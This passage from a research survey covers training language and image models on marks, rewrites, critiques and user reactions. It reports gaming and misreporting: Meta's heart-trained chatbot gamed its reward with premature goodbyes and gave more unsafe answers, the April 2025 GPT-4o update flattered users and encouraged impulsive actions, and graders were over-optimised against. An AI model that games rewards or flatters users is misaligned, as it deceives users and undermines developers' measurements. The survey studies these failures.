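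The final models differed less. On 200 test questions, raters preferred the model trained on marks 61 times and the one trained on comparisons 49 times, with the rest tied. Chance could produce a gap that small. The advantage was clearer on completeness, at 39 wins to 19. Separate rewards also need balancing. Without the reward for relevance, the model copied text from its sources and its answers became about three-quarters longer.

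### From marks to rewrites

CH-Wang and colleagues used raters' highlights to produce corrections. The raters read pairs of long answers that Llama 3.1 8B had written from a source document. They highlighted what they liked and disliked in each answer, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked spans per answer. The same Llama model then rewrote answers in steps, addressing each disliked span in turn from left to right. This gave 277 chains of rewrites, with 1,303 steps in total.

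The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair of answers, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain comparison. The difference is surprisingly small, since each pair received about ten marks and 40 ticked reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that raters already had to find the faults to compare such long answers, so marking them only recorded work already done. If so, marking will add proportionally more time where comparison is quick. Apple's designers took six times as long to sketch on a screen as to choose between two screens.

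The researchers then trained the Llama model on different kinds of pairs. Human judges compared the results on 40 new prompts, and an AI judge compared them on 138.

| What the model trained on | Elo, human judges | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further (original Llama) | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitation of the final rewrites | 1377 | 1353 |
| Comparisons of two answers | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original answer and first edit | 1525 | 1435 |
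| Original answer and final rewrite | 1612 | 1617 |
| Each step and the next, cut to 277 pairs | 1620 | 1602 |
| Each step and the next, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 | 1629 |

The best rewrite-trained model scores 169 points higher than the comparison-trained model, equivalent to a win rate of 73%. But the human judges made only 263 comparisons across seven models, so the 95% interval for that gap runs from 4 to 247 points, or a win rate of 51% to 81%. The AI judge's 2,898 comparisons give a narrower range of 207 to 291 points, though an AI judge may have its own biases. The bottom three rows differ too little to rank. Most of the gain seems to come from repairing the whole answer, and splitting the repair into steps adds little.

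All the preference training on rewrites also began with a model that had already learned to imitate the final rewrites, while training on comparisons began with the original Llama, because comparisons alone produce no rewrites to imitate. The imitation stage didn't improve the model's score, but it may have made the later training more effective. Training on comparisons from the same checkpoint would have shown whether it did. The two kinds of training also used different losses, DPO for comparisons and a DPO variant for all the rewrites, because the team tried several on each kind of pair and kept the one that did best on validation data.

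An 8-billion-parameter model is small, and the researchers don't know whether the method would improve the largest models. Those models make fewer obvious errors for raters to mark, but they should also write better corrections.

### Marks on images

Images suit this kind of feedback because a picture can be good everywhere except for one hand. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had three people examine each of 18,000 generated images and place points on anything implausible or inconsistent with the prompt. Each point covered a small disk, and averaging the three sets of disks gave a map of the likely flaws. The annotators also marked words in the prompt that the image did not depict, and scored the image for plausibility and other qualities.

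The researchers trained a model to predict this feedback for new images. They used the predicted maps to select regions for an image generator, Google's Muse, to repaint, and the paper shows examples of successful repairs. They also used the predicted plausibility scores to select images for fine-tuning Muse. Raters found the fine-tuned model's images more plausible in 52% of comparisons and less plausible in 17%. However, this improvement shows the value of scores rather than marks, since the marks played no part in choosing the images.

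Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) later used the marks in training. In *ImageDoctor*, they built a better predictor from the same 18,000 images. During reinforcement learning, they rewarded each pixel according to both the image's overall score and the flaws predicted at that spot. Training on whole-image scores alone raised a Stable Diffusion model from 0.82 to 1.03 on one automatic measure of human preference, and adding the flaw maps raised it to 1.10. Two other automatic measures also improved, but no people judged the images from this test.

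*Focus-N-Fix* (2025) also concentrates fine-tuning on flawed regions. *EditRefiner* (2026) applies this kind of marking to edited images, with three trained annotators marking visual flaws separately from places where the edit didn't follow the instruction.

In *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest test of whether the two images in a pair should differ only in the flawed part. They started with generated images of people that human checkers had found anatomically sound, then used software to damage one part, such as a hand, rather than correcting flawed images. Eleven annotators screened about 25,000 pairs of original and damaged images and kept 10,652.

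The researchers then trained FLUX, an open image generator, on different kinds of pairs, keeping the prompts, number of pairs and DPO loss the same. Before training, 41.7% of its images contained an anatomical error. Training on ordinary pairs, in which two separate images for a prompt were ranked, lowered the rate only to 41.5%. Training on the locally damaged pairs lowered it to 29.3%.

The preferred images in the damaged pairs were also better, because people had checked them all. This explains only a little of the gain, since imitating the good images alone lowered the error rate only to 39.1%. The advantage was smaller on SDXL, an older generator. There, 77.5% of images had errors after training on damaged pairs, compared with 82.3% after training on ranked pairs and 87.3% before training. An AI judge counted the errors and agreed with people in 82% of cases. In a separate human evaluation,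 the complete method, which also changed the loss, reduced errors on both generators.

### Why near-identical pairs can break DPO

The small difference between an output and its correction makes the pair informative, but it can also make training fail. When CH-Wang and colleagues used ordinary DPO on their stepwise rewrites, the model's output sometimes degenerated completely.

The DPO loss depends only on how much the chosen answer has gained in likelihood relative to the rejected one, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. Suppose a corrected answer starts with a probability of 4% and the original with 8%. (Real answers have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same.) After some training, the probabilities are 1% and 0.1%. The corrected answer is now a quarter as likely as before and the original one-eightieth as likely, so with λ = 1 the loss has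 fallen from 0.69 to 0.05. Almost 11 percentage points of probability have moved to answers that nobody judged.

Researchers call this likelihood displacement. It is more likely when the two answers are similar, because lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers the probability of the wording it shares with the chosen one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) notes that DPO can drive the probability of both answers towards zero. The damage depends on the task. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where few answers are correct and the displaced probability mostly ends up on wrong ones.

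*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) proves that displacement depends on how similar the two answers are in the model's internal representations. In its experiments, this similarity predicted which pairs would cause displacement, while the number of edits generally did not. A one-word correction may therefore be harmless, and two answers with quite different wording may still cause displacement.

### Losses that tolerate small differences

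One remedy is to penalize the rejected answer less. *DPO-Shift* (2025) multiplies the rejected answer's term in the loss by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.5, the change in the example above would reduce the loss only to 0.37, so making both answers less likely would improve the loss much less.

Another remedy is to add an imitation term, which directly raises the probability of the chosen answer. Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes using both edited answers and an imitation term. After choosing the better of two answers, annotators could edit it to improve it, which gave a ranking of edited over chosen over rejected. In DPO training, the team added a small imitation term for the preferred answer. They also left formatting tokens out of the loss, because these tend to appear in both answers and training would try to raise and lower their probability at the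 same time.

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, tested imitation, DPO and a combination of the two on edited summaries and emails. Another language model simulated the user, editing drafts to fit a hidden set of style preferences. The researchers measured how much this simulated user still had to change after training, as a fraction of the draft's length, so lower is better. The training edits addressed all the user's preferences in half the tests, while each edit addressed only some of them in the other half.

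| Training method | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Imitation worked much better on summaries when the edits were complete. If an edit fixes only some of the faults, a model that imitates it learns to reproduce the rest. DPO needs only the edited version to be better than the original, so it should cope better with partial edits, and it did beat imitation in both tests that used them. But on summaries with full edits, DPO left the model worse than no training. Models trained with DPO or the combined method also tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, so the researchers trimmed the repetition from every model's output before scoring it.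 The combined method was far better on summaries but gave no benefit on emails with partial edits, possibly because the researchers had weighted its two terms badly. None of the edits in these tests came from real users, who may edit less consistently.

Image researchers have found similar problems. When Li and colleagues trained FLUX with plain DPO on their damaged pairs, anatomy improved but a measure of overall image quality fell from 10.31 to 9.68. They made two changes. The first gave the damaged region 11 times the weight of the rest of the image. The second replaced DPO's loss, which always rewards a wider gap between the two images, with

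(gap − τ)²,

where τ is a small target. Once the gap reaches τ, widening it further increases the loss. The target alone restored the quality score but weakened the anatomical correction, with errors at 33.7%. With both changes, errors fell to 28.9% and quality rose to 10.36, slightly above the original model's. *InpaintDPO* (2025) uses a simpler trick for matched images: it crops the two differently, so that the shared subject no longer occupies the same pixels in both.

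Developers can also avoid the problem by training a reward model on the corrected pairs, as Wu, Swearngin and colleagues did. A reward model only has to score the corrected version higher, so the pair can't directly lower the probability of a good output. The generative model then trains on its own outputs, which differ from one another much more than a page and its corrected copy do. This approach requires training an extra model.

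## How does a model learn from written critiques?

A written critique must be converted into a text to imitate, a preference pair or a score before a model can be trained on it. A language model usually does this, and how much the critique helps depends largely on how it is converted.

### Four routes from a sentence to training

The answer told a user who wanted a soft yolk to boil an egg for twelve minutes. A rater writes, "Twelve minutes sets the yolk. The cooling advice is fine."

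The simplest method is to revise the answer and train the model to imitate the revision. Given the critique, a language model might write one version that changes twelve minutes to six, another that changes it to eight, and a third that keeps twelve and adds a warning. A scoring step picks the six-minute version, and the developers fine-tune the original model to produce it from the question alone.

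This method leaves the critique out of the training data. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that later methods kept it, so that the model also learns how a critique leads to a correction. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains the model to learn which answers go with which feedback, much as image generators learn from captions. A model can also be its own teacher. Suppose it gives "six" a 10% probability of being the next word, but 70% after reading the critique. Training moves the first figure towards the second, and does the same for all other words, so that the model no longer needs the critique. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) and *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) both use this method, though the second takes its feedback from error messages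 and automated judges, not people.

Developers can also pair the original with the revision, as they do with human corrections, and use the pair in DPO or to train a reward model.

The critique can also be used to teach a reward model to write its own. This reward model reads the question and both answers, writes a critique, and then picks the better answer. Training rewards the model for picking the six-minute answer, and rewards it more if its critique also makes the rater's point about the yolk.

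Finally, critiques can update a grader during training. Suppose a small model has been giving the twelve-minute answer high marks because it is clearly written. An expert reads a sample of answers and writes the critique. The developers then add a line to the grader's instructions ("check the cooking time against the yolk requested") or fine-tune the grader on the critique, which can change the scores of thousands of later answers.

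### Early tests in dialogue and summaries

For *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), Xu, Ung and colleagues collected several forms of feedback on the same conversations. Crowd workers asked chatbots that could search the internet for help with tasks such as choosing gravel for a driveway. They marked each reply as satisfactory or not. If it wasn't, they wrote what was wrong, then supplied a better search query, a relevant passage from the search results or a better reply, depending on where the chatbot had gone wrong. The team at Meta trained two chatbots of about 3 billion parameters on each form of feedback and counted how often people found the replies good.

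| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2, good replies | SeeKeR, good replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Free text | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Satisfactory or not | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to separate steps, such as the search query | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Satisfactory or not, plus corrections to steps | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Free text did worst, probably in large part because of how the team used it. They trained the chatbot to generate the critique, with a marker to show that it wasn't an ordinary reply. In the egg example, the model would learn to write "Twelve minutes sets the yolk", but nothing would turn that into better advice. The training method mattered for the other forms too. The team used the yes-or-no labels in the table to train a classifier that steered the chatbot word by word. When they used the same labels only to rerank finished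 replies, BlenderBot 2 scored 36.1%, slightly below free text. Xu and colleagues left open the possibility that a better algorithm would make better use of the text.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) tested a method in which a model revises summaries using written critiques and a model is then trained to imitate the revisions. For each of 5,000 Reddit posts, an annotator described the most important shortcoming of a model's summary, chose between two other summaries and wrote an ideal one. A 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model then wrote five revisions of the criticised summary and picked the best. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on different sets of summaries, and people compared the summaries it then produced with human-written ones.

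| System | Preferred to human summaries |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's instruction model, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on that model's first summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions | 31.3% |
| The same, picking the best of 64 with a reward model | 50.8% |

Each figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the lead of revisions over human summaries could easily be due to chance. Using a reward model trained on comparisons to pick the best of 64 summaries from the instruction model gave better results than any fine-tuned model, although it needed far more computation per summary. Adding the same selection step to the model trained on revisions brought it level with human writers, but selection would probably have helped the other fine-tuned models too.

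The critiques accounted for only part of the improvement in the revisions. People preferred revisions written without a critique to the first summary 59.4% of the time. With a critique, this rose to 63.9%, and picking the best of five raised it to 69.1%. Any study of critiques therefore needs a control in which the model revises without one.

### HelpSteer3: people who comment and people who edit

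*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected human critiques on a much larger scale. More than 7,000 annotators wrote comments of 50 to 250 words. Each response received three to five comments, and the team kept the three whose writers agreed most on how helpful the response was. This left comments on 81,642 responses. A separate group edited 14,461 of those responses to follow the comments. The dataset also contains the comparisons with explanations described in the first section.

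The Nvidia team then trained one 70-billion-parameter model to write comments and another to edit answers using those comments. Together, the two models raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on Arena Hard, an AI-judged test, from 62.4 to 74.8. The score of a stronger Nvidia model, Nemotron 70B, rose only from 85.0 to 87.0.

To test whether the comments mattered, the team trained another editor on the same edits without them. Before reinforcement learning, the editor trained with comments scored 86.4 on Arena Hard, and the one trained without them scored 84.5, slightly below the unedited answers. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the editor trained without comments did better, at 67.4 against 64.4. Comments may help mainly when an answer has a specific fault that the editor would otherwise miss, but the Arena Hard scores have margins of error of about 1.5 points, so the evidence is weak.

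With more computation, the system drafted eight answers, wrote enough comments to get about 16 useful ones on each, edited every answer and used a reward model to pick the best. This scored 91.0, compared with 88.5 for picking the best of 16 unedited drafts, which took about as much computation. A small human evaluation produced 44 valid comparisons between the full system and Nemotron's ordinary answers. People preferred the full system in 16, the ordinary answer in 7, and neither in the other 21. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 9% of the time.

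These gains required extra work on every request. The team also generated improved answers to about 22,000 prompts and fine-tuned models to produce them directly. Nemotron rose from 85.0 to 88.4. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 62.4 to 88.8, partly by imitating a stronger model. The reward model had helped choose the answers, so this result doesn't show how much the critiques contributed.

### Critiques and comparisons on the same prompts

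*Diverse AI Feedback For Large Language Model Alignment* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared critiques with other forms of feedback on the same 30,000 prompts, using GPT-3.5 in place of human raters. For critiques, GPT-3.5 suggested improvements and Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, revised its own answer. For corrections, GPT-3.5 rewrote Vicuna's answer. For comparisons, GPT-3.5 chose between two of Vicuna's answers. The researchers turned each form of feedback into pairs of answers and trained Vicuna on each set.

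GPT-4 scored the results from 1 to 5. The original Vicuna averaged 3.23. After DPO, the average rose to 3.68 with critiques, 3.60 with corrections and 3.78 with comparisons. Comparisons led overall only because of their scores on summaries; critiques did slightly better on dialogue and question answering. With PPO, comparisons scored highest on all three tasks.

The reward model trained on critique pairs was more accurate than the one trained on comparisons (86.5% against 73.5%), yet it led to worse outputs. Two-thirds of the test pairs compared an original with a revision, and a reward model may learn to recognise revisions by their length or style without learning much about quality.

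Yu and colleagues got the best results by mixing the forms of feedback. They used critiques where Vicuna was most certain of its answer, comparisons where it was least certain, and corrections in between. On a sample of 300 prompts, people preferred the DPO model trained on this mix to the one trained only on comparisons by 51% to 19%. A plausible reason is that a weak model can repair an answer it nearly had right, but on unfamiliar problems it benefits more from generating two different attempts and learning which is better.

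### Reward models that write a critique before choosing

Developers usually train these reward models by rewarding correct choices. But a guess between two options is right half the time, so training also reinforces bad critiques that happened to come before a correct choice.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used HelpSteer3's human critiques to measure how often models gave a flawed critique when they picked the right answer. The rate was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised 7-billion-parameter reward model. They counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match the human one closely enough, so a valid point that no annotator had raised could count as a flaw.

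The researchers, at Alibaba, added a bonus for good critiques. Their reward model earns −1 for badly formatted output, 0 for a wrong choice and 1 for a right one, plus the bonus if its critique's main points overlap enough with the human critique's, as measured by GPT-5 mini. A reward model that picked the six-minute egg because the answer was "clearer" would earn 1, while one that mentioned the set yolk would earn more. On 49 hand-labelled examples, this method correctly told good critiques from bad 86% of the time, compared with 49% when GPT-5 mini judged critiques without seeing a human one.

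Most preference data has no critiques, so the team trained another model to predict the bonus for the pairs without them. This step was essential because giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques worked worse than giving no bonus at all.

Across seven tests, the finished 7-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 63.4% of the time on average, against 61.6% without the bonus. (The paper prints 64.8% instead of 63.4%, but that average leaves out one of the seven tests.) The gain was modest, but it carried over to outputs when the researchers used each reward model to train the same chatbot for 100 steps. Averaged over four AI judges, the chatbot trained with the critique bonus won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, and its answers were shorter. Critiques from the reward model trained with the bonus were also more useful as instructions. When Gemini 2.5 Pro used them to revise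 programming answers, 87.2% of the answers passed their tests, compared with 82.3% when it used critiques from the model trained without the bonus.

Reducing the human critique to a single bonus still discards most of it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, turn it into a checklist instead. For the egg, the checklist might have three points: twelve minutes sets the yolk, six minutes keeps it soft, and both answers give sound cooling advice. A verifier counts the points that the reward model's critique gets right (m), leaves out (u) or gets wrong (e), and computes

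score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique with one correct point, one error and one omission scores 0.4. Errors are weighted twice as heavily as omissions, which discourages the model from padding its critique with guesses. If every attempt at a pair picks the wrong answer, the reward model tries again using the checklist with its mistakes marked, but without any indication of which answer should win. Training on 12,000 pairs with human critiques made it possible to generate checklists for another 48,000 pairs without them. The method outperformed Alibaba's on all seven reward-model tests the researchers used.

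### Updating a grader during training

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) paused training at intervals to collect an expert's critiques of the model's latest outputs and update the grader, so that the model would not over-optimise against it. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI alignment experiments. A copy of each model graded its outputs. Stronger Claude Opus models acted as the expert, writing long critiques and giving scores.

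Training directly on the expert's scores produced the largest gains, raising the expert's marks by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans, but it took on the order of 100,000 scored outputs. The table shows how much of that gain other methods achieved with less feedback from the expert.

| How the grader learned from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
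| Grading guidelines based on critiques | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores, less data | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on critiques and scores, more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Written guidelines helped the weak story grader but not Haiku, which already graded plans fairly well. Fine-tuning helped both. For stories, a grader that learned from the critiques alone did as well as one that was also given the expert's scores. A grader trained only on scores was much easier to exploit. Over-optimisation set in within 200 steps after every update, even with as much data as the largest fine-tuning run. However, the score-only grader also gave scores without writing any reasoning first, so the missing critiques may not be the only reason it was easier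 to exploit.

The experiment shows that detailed, consistent critiques can make a grader harder to exploit, but not that people would supply such critiques. Opus doesn't get tired and applies one set of preferences, whereas human experts disagree with each other and leave things out. Even the smallest fine-tuning run began with 3,000 critiques. Raters in an earlier study needed six minutes to mark up one long answer, and at that rate experts would need 300 hours to write the critiques before the first update. The Opus models also provided the final marks, so the results reflect Opus's judgments, and human readers might rank the stories differently. Ye and Benton acknowledge that a model is a simplified stand-in for an expert, and they ran each method only once or twice.

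### Vague comments and too much detail

Many critiques contain nothing a reviser can act on. HelpSteer3 found that its comment-writing model often described an answer's quality without suggesting an improvement, so the editor received only about two useful comments per answer. Generating more comments and favouring those with words such as "however" and "lack" raised that number to 16, and the score on the Arena Hard benchmark rose from 87.0 to 89.0.

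Differences in how specific the critiques were may also explain why early results were hard to repeat. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* used 100 critiques to bring GPT-3 to roughly human level at summarising. The researchers wrote those critiques themselves and often stated what the new summary should contain. When Scheurer and colleagues repeated the test with 100 critiques from hired annotators, the fine-tuned model did worse than the instruction model that had not been fine-tuned. Typed comments also did not improve the web-page generator in Apple's study with designers.

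More detail isn't always better, though. *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026) varied the presentation of critiques while holding their content fixed. Seven open models translated parliamentary sentences in six language directions and commented on one another's translations. Another model rewrote 29,400 of these comments in different styles, with instructions to keep the score, main issue and recommendation. The model that wrote each translation then revised it, and xCOMET, an automatic quality measure, scored the results out of 100.

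| Feedback given to the translator | Quality after revision |
|---|---|
| Short | 83.30 |
| Detailed | 80.67 |
| Structured, with labelled fields | 83.69 |
| One paragraph | 83.43 |
| Neutral tone | 83.50 |
| Positive tone | 81.78 |
| Negative tone | 81.69 |

Short feedback beat detailed feedback in all 42 combinations of translator and direction, and the result held on a smaller sample under a second automatic measure. But short feedback mostly avoided making the translations worse and didn't clearly improve them. Before any revision, they had averaged 83.46 across the full set of sentences. In a separate test, asking translators to try again without feedback raised the score by 0.39 points.

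The results for tone are less reliable. In a check of 84 rewrites, only 7 of the 12 negative ones fully preserved the original critique. The others often made a minor complaint sound serious. On the second quality measure, structured feedback also showed no benefit over the original comments.

Liu and colleagues found that revising answers based on critiques often made them worse. They did not train models on the revisions, but the finding matters for training because a developer who fine-tunes on revisions, or pairs them with the originals, assumes that the revisions are better. The critics were AI models that had not seen a reference translation, so human critiques might work better.

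### Revisers that can't follow a critique

A good critique helps only if the model revising the text can carry it out. Scheurer and colleagues asked models to remove up to three specified words from a sentence. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter version 8.2%, and smaller ones less than 2%. Current models are far more capable, but *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that even models such as Claude 3.7 failed to incorporate feedback fully. The researchers ruled out overconfidence, unfamiliar material and complex reasoning as explanations, and changing how the models sampled their answers helped only a little.

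Training can help a revising model act on critiques. Nvidia's editing model at first returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments pointed out clear faults. Human editors leave most of a text alone, so a model that imitates them can score well by copying. The team built a reward model from pairs that ranked a good edit above either an unchanged answer or an edit that didn't address the comments. The editing model stopped copying after reinforcement learning with this reward model.

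### A local remark learned as a general rule

A model can apply a critique too broadly, even when the revision it learns from is correct. A model that learns from the egg critique might start recommending six minutes to people who want a hard yolk. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem with instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." With existing methods, models that followed such feedback better where it applied also changed their behaviour more where it didn't.

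Their remedy starts from the single sentence of feedback. GPT-4 writes some prompts to which the feedback applies and others that look similar but to which it doesn't. In the egg example, these might be questions about soft-boiled and hard-boiled eggs. The researchers add unrelated prompts from an existing dataset. The model revises its own answers to the relevant prompts, then trains with DPO on pairs of original and revised answers. On all the other prompts, it trains to reproduce the answers it would have given before this training.

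The resulting models followed the feedback about as well as models that had it in their prompt, and they misapplied it 30% less. But the method relies on GPT-4 to infer where the feedback applies, because people rarely specify this. If GPT-4 gets this wrong, the method trains the model to keep the behaviour that the person wanted to change.

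## Can the people who use a product train it?

Researchers had to ask people or models for the critiques discussed so far. Users react to a product's answers without being asked, and in far greater numbers. Meta and OpenAI have both trained chatbots on such reactions, and users liked the results in live tests. But the chatbots also got worse in ways the reactions didn't capture.

### What users leave behind

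Suppose a user follows the recipe that boils an egg for twelve minutes and gets a hard yolk. She might leave several kinds of evidence of her reaction, and developers extract each kind differently.

| Signal | Example | How developers extract it |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb or reaction | A thumbs down on the recipe | The product stores the click with the conversation |
| Rephrased question | "How long for a runny yolk?" | A language model reads the conversation and labels the message |
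| Complaint | "Mine came out hard." | The same, and a model may then rewrite the recipe |
| Behaviour in the app | She doesn't come back | The product's logs show who returns |
| Recorded use | On a generated website, she clicks a dead button twice | Software records the screen, and a model that can process video describes the problem |

Clicks are easy to interpret but rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of the Meta AI chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages.

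Follow-up messages are much more common. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 26.5% repeated a request with feedback, such as a correction or an added detail, and 4.8% repeated one without feedback. Only 1.25% expressed praise.

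Finding this feedback automatically is difficult. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every follow-up message in about 110 conversations by hand, then gave the same task to GPT-4o-mini. Even with an improved prompt, the model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

The people who leave a signal may also differ from other users. Hearts on Meta AI cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in return for their conversation logs. When Jin and colleagues had a model summarise the preferences of 5,000 of these users, 84.5% appeared to want a serious, formal tone and 4.9% a casual, friendly one. A chatbot trained on hearts would learn mainly from people who prefer the casual, friendly tone.

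Praise can also reward bad behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praised the chatbot for complying when it should have refused. ("How do people game the feedback?" covers users who do this deliberately.) Refusals explained few of the complaints, as they made up less than 3% of the answers.

### Training a chatbot on hearts

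Han and colleagues, at Meta, chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. When the share of a new user's messages that received a heart was 10 percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. With the same difference in thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher, and with thumbs down they were 7% lower. These are only correlations, and people who enjoy chatting with a bot may both leave more hearts and come back more often.

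The team trained a model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart, using a million examples, 10% of which had a heart. At one heart per 1,000 messages, collecting those 100,000 hearts takes around 100 million messages. Replies without a heart counted as negative examples, although most users never react to anything. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the reply with the heart higher 85% of the time.

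The examples came from separate conversations, so the predictor was never trained on two answers to the same prompt. This may matter little. The researchers kept one answer from each pair in a public preference dataset and trained a reward model on the single labels. It was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap shrank with more data.

The predictor also forecast live results well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. But none of those versions had been trained on the predictor's score, so the correlation doesn't show that the score remains reliable once a model is trained to increase it.

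The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with three rewards. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every run, while the heart predictor had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
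| Unsafe answers in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% interval is 0.7% to 18.7% for the smaller gain and 18.7% to 37.4% for the larger one. Hearts are so rare that even a 28% gain adds only 280 per million replies.

The helpfulness scores come from a Bradley-Terry reward model, so if the team didn't rescale them, a gap of 0.25 means that raters would choose the original model's answer over the weight-0.3 model's about 56% of the time. Users rarely put a heart on a refusal, so the predictor gave low scores even to correct refusals, which probably explains the rise in unsafe answers. Filtering the training data for such cases helped only slightly, and the team relied on the safety reward to compensate.

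The farewells are a clear case of a model exploiting its reward. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model trained with a weight of 0.3 began ending conversations before the user had finished, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time. At the rates in the table, a million replies would gain those 280 hearts but contain about 20,800 more goodbyes. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

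Other changes were mainly in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The predictor was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. They considered the weight of 0.1 a reasonable balance. They also suggested counting the heart score only when a reply scores highly on helpfulness, but did not test this.

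### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Meta could see the drawbacks of its training because it measured helpfulness and safety separately from hearts. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had no separate measure of this problem.

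OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted mix of reward signals, which include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

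Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the thumbs score makes up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.64. If it makes up more than 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, and training makes flattery more likely even though the primary reward still favors the honest answer.

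OpenAI published no figures of this kind. It called its explanation an early assessment and noted that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. So nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem came from the thumbs data and how much from the other changes. ("Which biases do raters pass on, and how does training enlarge them?" covers why people reward agreement in the first place.)

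The new model generally looked good in offline evaluations, but none of those that OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. In a live test, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. That test tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Because the model had trained on such ratings, good ratings were to be expected and couldn't reveal what the training had damaged. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

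By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat personality and honesty problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when live tests looked good. It would also give more weight to testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models early, and revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction. Because these were plans, the two accounts can't show how well they worked. The leaked documents that 404 Media described in September 2026 show that OpenAI was still paying contractors to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

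### Learning from what users write next

Researchers have trained models on follow-up messages in two main ways.

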